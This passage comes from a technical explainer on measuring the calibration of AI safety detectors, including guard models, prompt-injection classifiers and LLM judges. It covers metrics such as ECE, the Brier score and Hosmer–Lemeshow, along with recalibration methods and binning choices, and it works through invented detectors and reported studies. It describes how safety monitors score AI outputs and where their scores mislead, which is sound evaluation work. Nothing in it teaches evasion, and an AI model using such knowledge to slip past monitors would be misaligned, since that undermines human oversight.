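The confidence is 0.7 for all 200 outputs, and 140 of the labels (70%) are correct, so the detector passes the confidence check. But its probability of harm is 20 percentage points too high in both groups. A developer would expect 100 harmful outputs and find 60. The confidence check misses this error because it pools the two groups, and the detector's underconfidence in one cancels its overconfidence in the other. A detector that is calibrated for harm is always calibrated for confidence, but the reverse does not hold.

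### Checks from weak to strong

Another invented detector, E, gives only five different scores to 1,000 outputs:

| Score | Outputs | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 320 | 40 | 12.5% |
| 0.10 | 160 | 40 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 160 | 120 | 75% |
| 0.98 | 320 | 280 | 87.5% |

The weakest check compares the mean score with the prevalence of harmful outputs. Both are 0.50 for detector E, so E passes, although its scores are clearly too extreme. The check detects only an overall tendency to score too high or too low.

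The next check fits a logistic regression of the labels on the log-odds of the scores:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the score and q is the fitted probability of harm. A calibrated detector has an intercept, a, of 0 and a slope, b, of 1. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the middle. E has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5. For example, a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, and halving the log-odds gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Researchers often estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, which makes it another version of the comparison of means.

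The regression fits a straight line, so it misses errors that alternate above and below the line. Suppose detector F gives scores of 0.10, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.90 to 200 outputs each, and the harm rates are 15%, 15%, 85% and 85%. Its intercept is exactly 0 and its slope exactly 1, yet every score is wrong by 5 or 10 points. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem because their log-odds are infinite. Researchers usually replace them with values just inside the limits. For a detector like the reasoning guard that Na tested, with 99.8% of its scores at the extremes, the slope depends mostly on the values chosen. Moving those scores inside the limits by 0.001 instead of 0.0000001 would more than double the slope.

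A reliability diagram can show calibration errors of any shape. The researcher divides the scores into bins and plots each bin's harm rate against its mean score. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. E's points lie above the diagonal at low scores and below it at high scores, while F's points cross it several times. The plot can mislead when bins contain few outputs. In a bin with 20 outputs and a true harm rate of 70%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

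The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) × |h_k − p̄_k|,

where n_k is the number of outputs in bin k, h_k is their harm rate, p̄_k is their mean score and N is the total number of outputs. The confidence version replaces h_k with the share of correct labels and p̄_k with the mean confidence. With one bin per score, E has an ECE of 0.115 and F has 0.075. With only two bins, split at 0.5, F's ECE falls to 0.025 because errors in opposite directions cancel within each bin, a weakness that the next section examines.

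ECE can also be misleadingly low when harm is rare. Suppose 990 outputs score 0.001 and are all benign, while 10 score 0.9 and only three of those are harmful. The ECE is 0.007, although the detector overestimates the risk of the outputs it flags by a factor of three.

None of these checks allows for chance, which the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic does:

H = Σ (O_k − E_k)²/(n_k × p̄_k × (1 − p̄_k)),

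where O_k is the number of harmful outputs in group k and E_k = n_k × p̄_k is the number that the scores predict. Researchers usually form ten groups of equal size. For a finished detector on new data, they compare H with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are groups, or two fewer if they fitted the detector to the same data. E's lowest group has 40 harmful outputs where the scores predict 6.4, which contributes 33.6²/6.272 = 180. The total is 440, and anything above 11.1 is significant for five groups.

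The statistic H tests for any miscalibration, including amounts too small to matter in practice. If 51% of the outputs with a score of 0.50 are harmful, that group adds 0.4 to H when it has 1,000 outputs and 40 when it has 100,000. A badly calibrated detector can therefore pass on a small test set, and a detector calibrated well enough for practical use can fail on a very large one.

### The Brier score

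The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)², where y_i is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a benign one. Lower is better. It needs no bins, and it measures calibration and discrimination together. If the outputs are grouped by score, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(p̄_k − h_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(h_k − π)² + π(1 − π),

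where π is the prevalence. The first part is the calibration error. The second is larger when harm rates differ more between groups, so it rewards discrimination. The third depends only on the base rate and is the same for every detector on the same test set. For E, the parts are 0.014, 0.110 and 0.250, which give a Brier score of 0.154. Perfect calibration would lower it only to 0.140.

A detector can therefore have a better Brier score than another despite being worse calibrated, if it is better at separating harmful outputs from harmless ones. Brier scores from different test sets are also hard to compare, because they depend partly on the base rate. A detector that gives every output a score equal to the prevalence has a Brier score of 0.25 if half the outputs are harmful, but about 0.001 if one in 1,000 is.

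### Turning scores into probabilities

A logistic regression outputs a probability directly. With an ordinary fit, the mean probability on the training data equals the prevalence of harmful outputs in that data. The two can differ on new outputs, especially for a linear probe with more weights than training examples, because the fit can separate the classes perfectly and push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. A guard model's probability comes from its raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe", and an LLM judge may state a probability or only a rating, but neither number necessarily matches the frequency of harm.

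Recalibration uses labelled validation data to replace a score with a better probability. Platt scaling converts a score s to 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bs))), with a and b chosen to minimize the log loss. The log loss is the average of −ln p over harmful outputs and −ln(1 − p) over benign ones, where p is the predicted probability of harm, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A harmful output has a loss of 0.7 if p is 0.5 and 6.9 if p is 0.001. Platt scaling also works for word counts and ratings, because s can be any number.

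Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the score by a single parameter, the temperature T. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For E, a T of 2 turns 0.98 into 0.875 and 0.90 into 0.75, which removes all of its calibration error. But a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any T, so temperature scaling cannot correct a detector whose scores are all too high.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected probability never falls as the score rises. If 30% of the outputs that score 0.4 are harmful but only 20% of an equal number that score 0.5 are, the method gives both groups 0.25. It would correct detector F, which Platt scaling on the log-odds would leave unchanged because the slope is already 1. But because the method is so flexible, many of the steps in its fitted curve would reflect chance if it were fitted with 20 harmful outputs. Merging groups also creates ties, which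 can change the AUROC slightly, while the other two methods leave it the same as long as b is positive.

### When prevalence changes

Good calibration on a test set does not carry over to live traffic with a different prevalence of harm. If harm becomes rarer but harmful and benign outputs each look the same as before, the odds of harm at every score are multiplied by the new prevalence odds divided by the old.

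After temperature scaling, E's top score is 0.875, or odds of 7 to 1, in a test set where half the outputs are harmful. If only one output in 1,000 is harmful in live use, the odds shrink by a factor of 999, and an output with that score has a 0.7% probability of being harmful. The AUROC and the slope do not change, but the intercept falls by ln 999, or 6.9. A developer who knows both prevalences can correct the scores without new labels by subtracting 6.9 from the log-odds. This correction fails if the harmful outputs change, for example because attackers have found new methods.

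LLaDA-Guard, a guard model built by Lek and colleagues, relies on this assumption. It hides parts of the text and measures how much better it can reconstruct them given the label "unsafe" than given the label "safe". The paper converts the difference into a probability with a formula that assumes both classes are equally common. This probability needs the same correction before a developer can use it on traffic where harm is rare.

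### Should both detectors be recalibrated before the comparison?

The main argument for recalibrating is that it is cheap, and a developer with labelled data would do it anyway. With a word count there is no choice, because it is not a probability. The results of Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, show how much recalibration can change a comparison. They tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions, on 47,611 inputs. Jev is a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities, and Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier with 86 million parameters. The last row, which is not from the paper, shows what a constant score of 0.5 would get:

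| Detector | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, raw | 0.821 | 0.817 | 5.06 |
| Prompt Guard 2, temperature-scaled | 0.571 | 0.439 | 1.10 |
| Jev, as supplied | 0.541 | 0.440 | 1.43 |
| LLM judge, raw | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.66 |
| LLM judge, temperature-scaled | 0.269 | 0.165 | 0.55 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Jev looks far better calibrated than the raw classifier. It is about level with the scaled classifier on ECE and Brier score, and worse on log loss. But Lan and colleagues did not recalibrate Jev, so the second comparison favours the classifier. They say recalibrating Jev would help separate how well its calibration transfers from how well it can adapt.

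The argument against recalibrating is that many developers have no labelled data from their own traffic, so they need to know how good the probabilities are as supplied. Recalibration on data that closely resembles the test set can also make a detector look more reliable than it will be in use. In the table, by contrast, the calibration data were probably quite different from the test data, where 88.2% of inputs were attacks. This is because the Prompt Guard 2 probabilities were still much worse than a constant 0.5 after scaling, although a high enough temperature would have brought them close to 0.5. The judge's ECE rose after scaling while its log loss fell, so whether scaling helped depends on the measure used.

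A developer with validation data can compare two detectors most fairly by recalibrating both with the same method on the same outputs, and also reporting the results from before recalibration. Once both are well calibrated, most of the remaining difference in Brier score is due to discrimination.

### What studies of guard models found

In the main early study, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. On responses, the average ECE ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0%. On prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average, at 14.4%. The most common fault was overconfidence, and several guards made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence.

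Calibration also depended on which AI system wrote the responses. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from one model and 37.3% on responses from another, although some of the per-model subsets were small. A detector calibrated on one system's outputs may therefore need recalibrating for another's.

One likely cause is that guards rely on the prompt when they should be judging the response. When Liu and colleagues replaced every response with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 rated the blank 63% likely to be safe, on average, after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. In each of 250 pairs, Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. After the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged was 42 percentage points higher for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard.

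The same paper compares 13 guards. The table shows six of them. The first column of results is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six datasets. The next three are averages over those six plus a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, and the last is the average ECE on the three datasets of responses, calculated from the paper's results:

| Guard | Precision-recall area | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | ECE, responses only |
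|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 | 0.089 |
| WildGuard | 0.93 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 | 0.069 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.93 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 | 0.070 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.91 | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.35 | 0.065 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.87 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 | 0.122 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.84 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 | 0.139 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but has a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3, which ranks them much worse. Always predicting 0.5 gives a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. Llama Guard 4 has a worse log loss than this but a much better Brier score, so it must have made some extremely confident mistakes.

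LLaDA-Guard's calibration advantage comes from its results on prompts, although Lek and colleagues describe it as "stable across individual benchmarks". On responses, its ECE is level with WildGuard's and slightly higher than Granite Guardian's. They report no confidence intervals for these figures and did not recalibrate the other guards, some of which might match LLaDA-Guard's calibration with a single fitted temperature.

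Whether temperature scaling improves a detector's calibration depends on the data used to fit the temperature. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted a temperature for each of four general language models on half of its data and tested it on the other half, with 20 random splits. The average expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 3.2 to 5.0, for example from 0.169 to 0.037 for Gemma 2. The temperatures were between 5.9 and 9.0, high enough to lower a score of 0.99 to 0.69 or less. Liu and colleagues instead fitted each temperature on XSTest prompts and applied it to other datasets. On responses, the average ECE fell by only 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points for eight guards and rose by 3.1 points for MD-Judge.

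They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labeled examples. It divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label for a blank input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplied its odds of harm by 199, which is like assuming that harmful prompts are much more common. The method cut the ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on a set of harmful prompts but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

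Training can also improve calibration. Pinneri and Louizos trained six guards to give paraphrases of a response similar scores, which lowered ECE by up to 40% and usually raised accuracy. They also report that, for ShieldGemma, temperature scaling cut the share of ambiguous responses whose label changed under paraphrase from 50% to 3%. But scaling leaves every score on the same side of 0.5, so the total number of changed labels stays the same and the guard is no more consistent. The share probably fell because scaling moved many stable responses into the range that counts as ambiguous.

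### False alarms that recalibration leaves in place

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested whether poor calibration explains why prompt-injection detectors flag harmless prompts about security. They trained two language models of different sizes, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, as detectors and fitted a temperature to each on validation data:

| | DeBERTa, raw | DeBERTa, scaled | DistilBERT, raw | DistilBERT, scaled |
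|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE** | 0.0114 | 0.0052 | 0.0114 | 0.0049 |
| **Brier score** | 0.0116 | 0.0108 | 0.0153 | 0.0148 |
| **FPR on hard benign prompts** | 38.3% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Scaling roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier score barely changed, because calibration error was only a small part of it. The false positive rate could not change, because the threshold was 0.5 and scaling does not move any score across 0.5.

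Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores could bring the hard prompts back below the threshold, although Shire and Kim argue that it could not, because 32% of them scored above 0.9 in one training run. Platt scaling with a large negative intercept would lower those scores below 0.5, but it would also lower the scores of all the attacks ranked below them. The detectors were well calibrated on ordinary test data and badly calibrated on the hard prompts, so a single correction cannot suit both.

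Moving the threshold did not solve the problem either. DeBERTa's lowest FPR on the hard prompts from public datasets averaged 22.6% when its F1 score on ordinary data had to stay at 0.95 or more. Retraining with 419 additional harmless prompts about security cut the FPR from 48% to 0.1% on hard prompts written for the benchmark in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on those from public datasets.

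## How much does a calibration result depend on the bins?

A change of bins can reverse which of two detectors looks better calibrated. Suppose two more invented detectors, G and H, score the same 20 outputs, of which 5 are harmful. G gives ten outputs a score of 0.1 (3 are harmful) and the other ten a score of 0.4 (2 are harmful). H gives all 20 a score of 0.15. Their expected calibration error (ECE) then depends on the width of the bins:

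| Bin width | ECE of G | ECE of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With a bin width of 0.5, all the scores fall into one bin. G's mean score is 0.25, which equals the harm rate of 5 in 20, so its ECE is 0. With a width of 0.25, G's scores fall into two bins. The lower bin has a mean score of 0.1 and a harm rate of 0.3, and the upper bin has a mean score of 0.4 and a harm rate of 0.2. The mean score is therefore 0.2 too low in the lower bin and 0.2 too high in the upper bin, which gives an ECE of 0.2. H's scores all fall into one bin at either width, so its ECE does not change.

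The narrower bins describe G's errors on these outputs more accurately, but some of those errors may be due to chance. If a score of 0.1 were exactly right, there would still be a 7% chance that three or more of ten such outputs were harmful. If 0.4 were right, there would be a 17% chance that two or fewer of ten were harmful. Narrow bins can therefore show errors that would disappear with more data, though wide bins can hide real ones.

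### Errors that cancel within a bin

Splitting a bin can never lower ECE. The gap in the whole bin is a weighted average of the gaps in its parts, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancel until the bin is split. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins splits every bin in two, so ECE can only rise or stay the same. Going from 10 to 15 moves some of the existing boundaries, so ECE can rise or fall.

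Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) constructed an extreme case in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. Adapted to harm detection, their example is a detector that gives 450 harmful outputs a score of 0.48 and 550 benign outputs a score of 0.42. It separates the classes perfectly, but its probabilities are wrong by 52 percentage points for harmful outputs and 42 for benign ones. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 outputs fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, and the ECE is 0.003. With 20 bins, the ECE is 0.465.

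Errors in a real detector's scores rarely cancel completely within a bin, but partial cancellation is common enough to matter. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, the calibration error measured with bins is never larger than the true error. For a classifier of photographs from the ImageNet dataset, the error measured with 15 bins was about 0.02, but the true error was at least twice as large. The paper prevents cancellation by rounding the recalibrated scores so that every output in a bin gets the same score. Rounding loses some information, but the loss is small if there are many bins.

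More bins do not always solve the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives an example in which the harm rate alternates between too high and too low for the score, 25 times over the range. Ten bins would capture at most 40% of the squared error, however many outputs the researcher labels. Few real detectors have such a pattern, but a researcher cannot rule it out from the binned result alone. The paper also cites a proof that no method can estimate the true error accurately for every possible detector without some assumption about how smoothly the harm rate changes with the score.

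### Errors that appear by chance

ECE cannot be negative, so random deviations in either direction raise it. Even a perfectly calibrated detector will therefore have an ECE above 0 on almost any test set.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for a calibrated detector whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With n outputs in K equal-count bins, each bin holds n/K outputs. In a bin with a mean score of p, the gap between harm rate and mean score has an average of 0 and a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)K/n). If a normal error has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s, its average absolute value is s√(2/π), or about 0.80s. The average of √(p(1 − p)) over evenly spread values of p is π/8, or about 0.39. Multiplying these gives

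expected ECE ≈ √(2/π) × (π/8) × √(K/n) ≈ 0.31 × √(K/n).

For several test set sizes, this is:

| Outputs | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

The true calibration error is 0 in every cell, so a detector with a reported ECE of 0.10 from 100 outputs and ten bins may be perfectly calibrated.

Chatterjee and Barber derive a matching result for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. For the same kind of detector, its expected value is about K/(6n). This explains why, in their simulations, using one bin for every 20 outputs gave results that stayed too high as the test set grew. K/n is then always 1/20, so the expected value stays at about 1/120, equivalent to a typical gap of 0.09. Using ten bins at every sample size missed errors that changed quickly with the score. Setting K to the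 square root or cube root of n worked better in large samples, but the sample size needed depended on the shape of the errors, which a researcher doesn't know in advance.

Chance inflates the ECE of a well-calibrated detector more than that of a badly calibrated one, so the two look more alike. Suppose the gap in every bin has a standard error of 0.12. A perfectly calibrated detector then has an expected ECE of about 0.10. If another detector's true gap is 0.10 in every bin, its expected ECE is only about 0.13, because random errors often offset the true gap. The detectors' expected ECEs therefore differ by only about 0.03, although the true difference is 0.10.

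Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern in simulations based on ten image classifiers. They also simulated how many examples it takes to show that a detector is miscalibrated at all, measuring the error as the square root of the mean squared gap. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. Many test sets in this field, especially those with few harmful outputs, are too small to show that one good detector is slightly better calibrated than another.

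Bootstrapping increases the inflation. Each resample adds random error to the error already in the test set, so the resampled ECEs of a calibrated detector average about √2 times the ECE expected from the original test set. With 100 outputs and ten bins, that is about 0.14 instead of 0.10. A simple percentile interval can therefore lie mostly above the value it is supposed to surround.

### Equal-width and equal-count bins

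Equal-width bins divide the range of scores evenly, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of outputs. The choice matters most when nearly all outputs are benign and nearly all scores are close to 0. Here is an invented detector on 10,000 outputs:

| Score | Outputs | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4,800 | 72 | 1.5% |
| 0.025 | 4,800 | 72 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
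| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 70% |

With one bin per score, the ECE is 0.0136. Ten equal-width bins put the 9,600 low-scoring outputs in a single bin, where their errors cancel exactly, so only the errors at 0.4 and 0.8 remain and the ECE is 0.004. Ten equal-count bins have 1,000 outputs each, so nine contain only scores of 0.005 and 0.025. The tenth mixes all 400 high-scoring outputs with 600 low-scoring ones, and the errors at 0.4 and 0.8 cancel. With ten equal-count bins, the ECE is 0.009 if the harmful outputs are spread evenly among outputs with the same score.

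Both figures are computed correctly, but they describe different errors. Equal-count bins obscure the error at a score of 0.8, which matters to a developer who blocks outputs above 0.5. If a developer instead uses the scores to estimate how much harm goes unflagged, the important error is that the lowest scores understate the risk by a factor of three, and equal-width bins obscure it. Nixon and colleagues similarly point out that, for rare events, the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 may matter more than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301, yet it barely affects an average gap.

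Most published results use equal-width bins, usually 15, according to Roelofs and colleagues. In their simulations, equal-count bins consistently gave values closer to the true error. The advantage was greatest when most scores were near one end of the range, as they often are for guard models. Nixon and colleagues also prefer equal-count bins, because one or two equal-width bins often contain most of the data. However, they warn that equal-count bins can become very wide where scores are sparse.

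Equal-count bins have another problem with LLM judges, which tend to repeat a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence scores. To fill equal-count bins, a program then has to split outputs with identical scores between bins, and the result can depend on the order of the file. For example, detector H gives all 20 outputs the same score. If the file lists the 5 harmful outputs first and the program makes two bins of ten, the harm rates in the bins are 50% and 0%, and H's ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.25. With so few distinct scores, one bin per score is a better choice.

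On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Dai and Wang compared the two kinds of bins, ten of each, on the same answers:

| Model | Confidence scale | Equal-width ECE | Equal-count ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to 100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to 20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0 to 100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0 to 20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

Changing the kind of bin lowers the ECE by about a third, a drop of at least 0.03. In the previous section, the ECEs of Granite Guardian, WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard on responses differed by only 0.005, so their order means little without results from several bin choices and an estimate of the random error.

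### Do the bins change which detector wins?

The number of equal-width bins also affected Dai and Wang's ECE values. They report that the ECE for GPT-5.2 changed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but the values in their table, 0.082 and 0.102, differ by 24%. The scale from 0 to 20 still had the lowest ECE, and the scale from 0 to 100 the highest, whether they used 10, 15 or 20 bins.

This is good evidence that a ranking can stay the same when the number of bins changes, but it does not show that the same is true when the kind of bin changes. With equal-width bins, the 0-to-20 scale beats the 0-to-100 scale by about 0.03 for both models. With equal-count bins, it beats it by only 0.003, which is well within random error for a test of 1,000 questions. Dai and Wang's main argument for the shorter scale uses a different measure, so the choice of bins affects only their calibration result.

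Rankings were much less stable in the earlier experiments by Nixon and colleagues. They applied eight recalibration methods to one image classifier and ranked them by calibration error with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average correlation between rankings was 0.37 with equal-width bins and 0.59 with equal-count bins, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Temperature scaling ranked first of the eight by ordinary ECE, which uses equal-width bins, but fifth when only the bin type was changed to equal-count.

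These studies probably differ because eight recalibrated versions of one model are likely to have small, similar errors, so a slight change in measurement can reorder them. Large differences are less sensitive to the bins. In the previous section, the raw Prompt Guard 2 had an ECE of 0.821 and the raw LLM judge had an ECE of 0.221, and the choice of bins is very unlikely to account for a gap that large.

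Roelofs and colleagues proposed using the data to set the number of bins. Their sweep method starts with a few equal-count bins and adds more for as long as the harm rate never falls from one bin to the next. They tested whether it would pick the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. It did so for seven, and ordinary ECE with 15 bins did so for three of those seven. The comparison therefore depends on the four classifiers for which only the sweep picked the best method, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.125. The ten classifiers also came from only three datasets.

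The sweep assumes that a higher score never means a lower risk. Roelofs and colleagues used fitted curves that make the same assumption to judge which recalibration method was best, which may have helped the sweep in their test. For detector G, whose harm rate falls from 30% to 20% as the score rises, the sweep would stop at a single bin and report an error of 0. That is sensible if the fall is due to chance, but if the detector really does get the order wrong, the sweep would hide the problem. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) nonetheless used the sweep for 30 language models in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, because ECE is sensitive to the bins.

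### Groups in the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test has the same weakness, because it also pools outputs into groups. Detector F from the previous section gave scores of 0.10, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.90 to 200 outputs each, and the shares of those outputs that were harmful were 15%, 15%, 85% and 85%. With one group per score, the statistic is 32.4 and p is about 0.000002. If the researcher merges the two lower groups and the two upper ones, the statistic for the same 800 outputs falls to 3.5 and p rises to 0.18.

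Small details of the grouping can matter too. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) calculated p-values for real predictions with every number of groups from 5 to 20 and five ways of forming them. The p-values varied substantially with the number of groups, and widely between four versions of equal-count grouping with the same number of groups. Most papers would not mention which version they used. A researcher who tried all 80 combinations could probably find a p-value to support either conclusion.

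*A distributed regression analysis application based on SAS software. Part I* (2018) gives another example. Its program works with summarized data, which it expands into separate rows before forming ten groups. Without the expansion, the statistic would have been 18.1, with a p-value of 0.02.

The groups can have equal numbers of outputs or cover fixed score ranges. A review, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), reports that groups of equal size are more stable, partly because some fixed ranges may contain no outputs, which reduces the number of groups. It also mentions that, however outputs are grouped by score, those with similar scores may differ in other ways. A detector that scores long answers too high and short ones too low can therefore pass the test if every group contains both kinds.

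As the previous section noted, the test can pass a badly calibrated detector when there are few outputs and fail a nearly perfect one when there are many. The table shows its approximate power for a finished detector with ten equal groups and scores between 0.4 and 0.6, if the true harm rate differs from the score by the same amount in every group:

| Outputs | 1-point error | 5-point error |
|---|---|---|
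| 100 | 5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 22% | almost 100% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The review cites modified versions of the test designed for large samples.

The number of groups also affects power. If the 5-point errors all go in the same direction, using a single group raises the power with 1,000 outputs from 55% to nearly 90%, because the test has less random variation to allow for. If half of the errors go in each direction, a test with a single group has almost no chance of detecting them.

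### What to report

Researchers should choose the kind and number of bins before seeing the results, for the same reason that they should choose a non-inferiority margin in advance. They should also decide beforehand how to bin tied scores and scores that fall exactly on a boundary. An LLM judge may give hundreds of outputs a score of exactly 0.9, and grouping them with the scores just above rather than just below can change the ECE noticeably.

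It also helps to report the ECE for several numbers of bins, such as 5, 10 and 20, with one chosen in advance as the main result. If the detector with the lower ECE changes with the number of bins, the test has not shown which one is better calibrated. A short table of the number of outputs, number of harmful outputs, mean score and harm rate in each bin lets readers merge bins themselves and see whether a large gap between mean score and harm rate comes from 500 outputs or from 5.

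Every ECE should also be compared with the value that a perfectly calibrated detector would get by chance. A program can estimate this value by keeping the detector's scores and replacing each label with a random one that is "harmful" with a probability equal to the score. It then calculates the ECE with the same bins and repeats the process, say, 1,000 times. The average of the simulated ECEs is the value to expect under perfect calibration, and a perfectly calibrated detector would exceed their 95th percentile only about 5% of the time.

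Each detector needs its own simulation, because the result depends on its scores. With 1,000 outputs and ten equal-count bins, a calibrated detector with evenly spread scores has an average ECE of 0.031 and a 95th percentile of about 0.044. For a calibrated detector whose scores are all close to 0.01, the figures are about 0.007 and 0.011. An ECE of 0.02 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration in a detector with evenly spread scores, but strong evidence of it in one with scores near 0.01.

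## Which calibration checks avoid bins?

Several methods measure calibration without bins or set the bins from the data. Each requires either another choice in place of the number of bins or an assumption about how the harm rate changes with the score, and none makes up for a small test set. Three detectors from the last two sections show how the methods differ. G gives ten outputs a score of 0.1 (3 are harmful) and ten a score of 0.4 (2 are harmful). H gives each of the same 20 outputs a score of 0.15. F gives 800 outputs four different scores, which are alternately too low and too high.

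### Isotonic reliability diagrams

In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan draw the reliability diagram with isotonic regression, the recalibration method described earlier. The method starts with each output's label, 0 or 1, as its estimate, then merges neighbouring outputs until the estimates never fall as the score rises. In the nine-output example, the complex detector's labels in order of score are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Only the fifth and sixth are out of order, so both get their average, 0.5. The diagram then has three steps, at 0, 0.5 and 1. These steps are bins, and the data determine the edges of each bin.

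The diagram requires no choices from the researcher. It approaches the true curve as the test set grows, provided that the harm rate never falls as the score rises. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that the fit is suboptimal when this assumption fails. For G, the diagram has a single step at 0.25, so it hides the falling harm rate, as the sweep method does.

With few outputs, the steps are too extreme. The diagram for the nine outputs implies that everything scoring 0.8 or more is harmful, based on only three outputs. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recommends adding consistency bands, which show the range where the diagram would probably lie at each score if the detector were calibrated. On a small test set the bands are wide, which shows that the steps are unreliable.

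### Kernels and running totals

Smooth ECE, a measure by Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces bins with a kernel, a bell-shaped curve that spreads each output's residual (its label minus its score) over nearby scores. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation, which adds up the spread residuals at every score and averages the absolute values of the sums. Residuals of opposite sign cancel if their scores are close together compared with the width of the kernel.

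The kernel width matters as much as the number of bins does, but a rule fixes the width at the value that equals the resulting smooth ECE. For G, smooth ECE is 0.20 with a very narrow kernel and almost 0 with a very wide one, and it equals the width at 0.14. H has only one score, so its smooth ECE is 0.10 at any width. Like ordinary ECE, smooth ECE cannot be negative, so chance variation raises it.

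The cumulative-difference measures of Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues do not need a bin width. The program sorts the outputs by score and keeps a running total of the residuals, divided by the number of outputs. The total rises where scores are too low and falls where they are too high. One measure is the total's largest distance from zero, and the other is the difference between its highest and lowest points. For a calibrated detector with 1,000 outputs and evenly spread scores, the largest distance averages about 0.016, roughly half the same detector's ten-bin ECE.

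However, these measures miss errors that alternate between overestimates and underestimates. F's running total goes to 0.0125, −0.0125, 0.0125 and back to 0. A perfectly calibrated detector's total would move about that far from 0 by chance, but the Hosmer–Lemeshow test with one group per score gave F a p-value of about 0.000002.

### Removing the error that is due to chance

Debiased ECE keeps the bins but corrects for chance error. It squares the gap in each bin and subtracts h(1 − h)/(n − 1), where h is the bin's harm rate and n is its number of outputs. H has a squared gap of 0.01, and the correction is 0.25 × 0.75/19 = 0.0099, so almost nothing remains. For G, with one bin per score, the squared gap is 0.04 in both bins, and an average of 0.019 remains after the correction. The result can be negative, and errors can still cancel within a bin. The sweep method described earlier also keeps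 the bins. It chooses the number of bins from the data but does not subtract the chance error.

The ranking approach of Chatterjee and Barber uses neighbouring outputs instead of bins. With the outputs sorted by score, it calculates

R = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁),

where y is the label and p the score. Neighbours have nearly the same score, so they share any calibration error, and their residuals tend to have a positive product. Their random errors are independent, so those products average out to zero.

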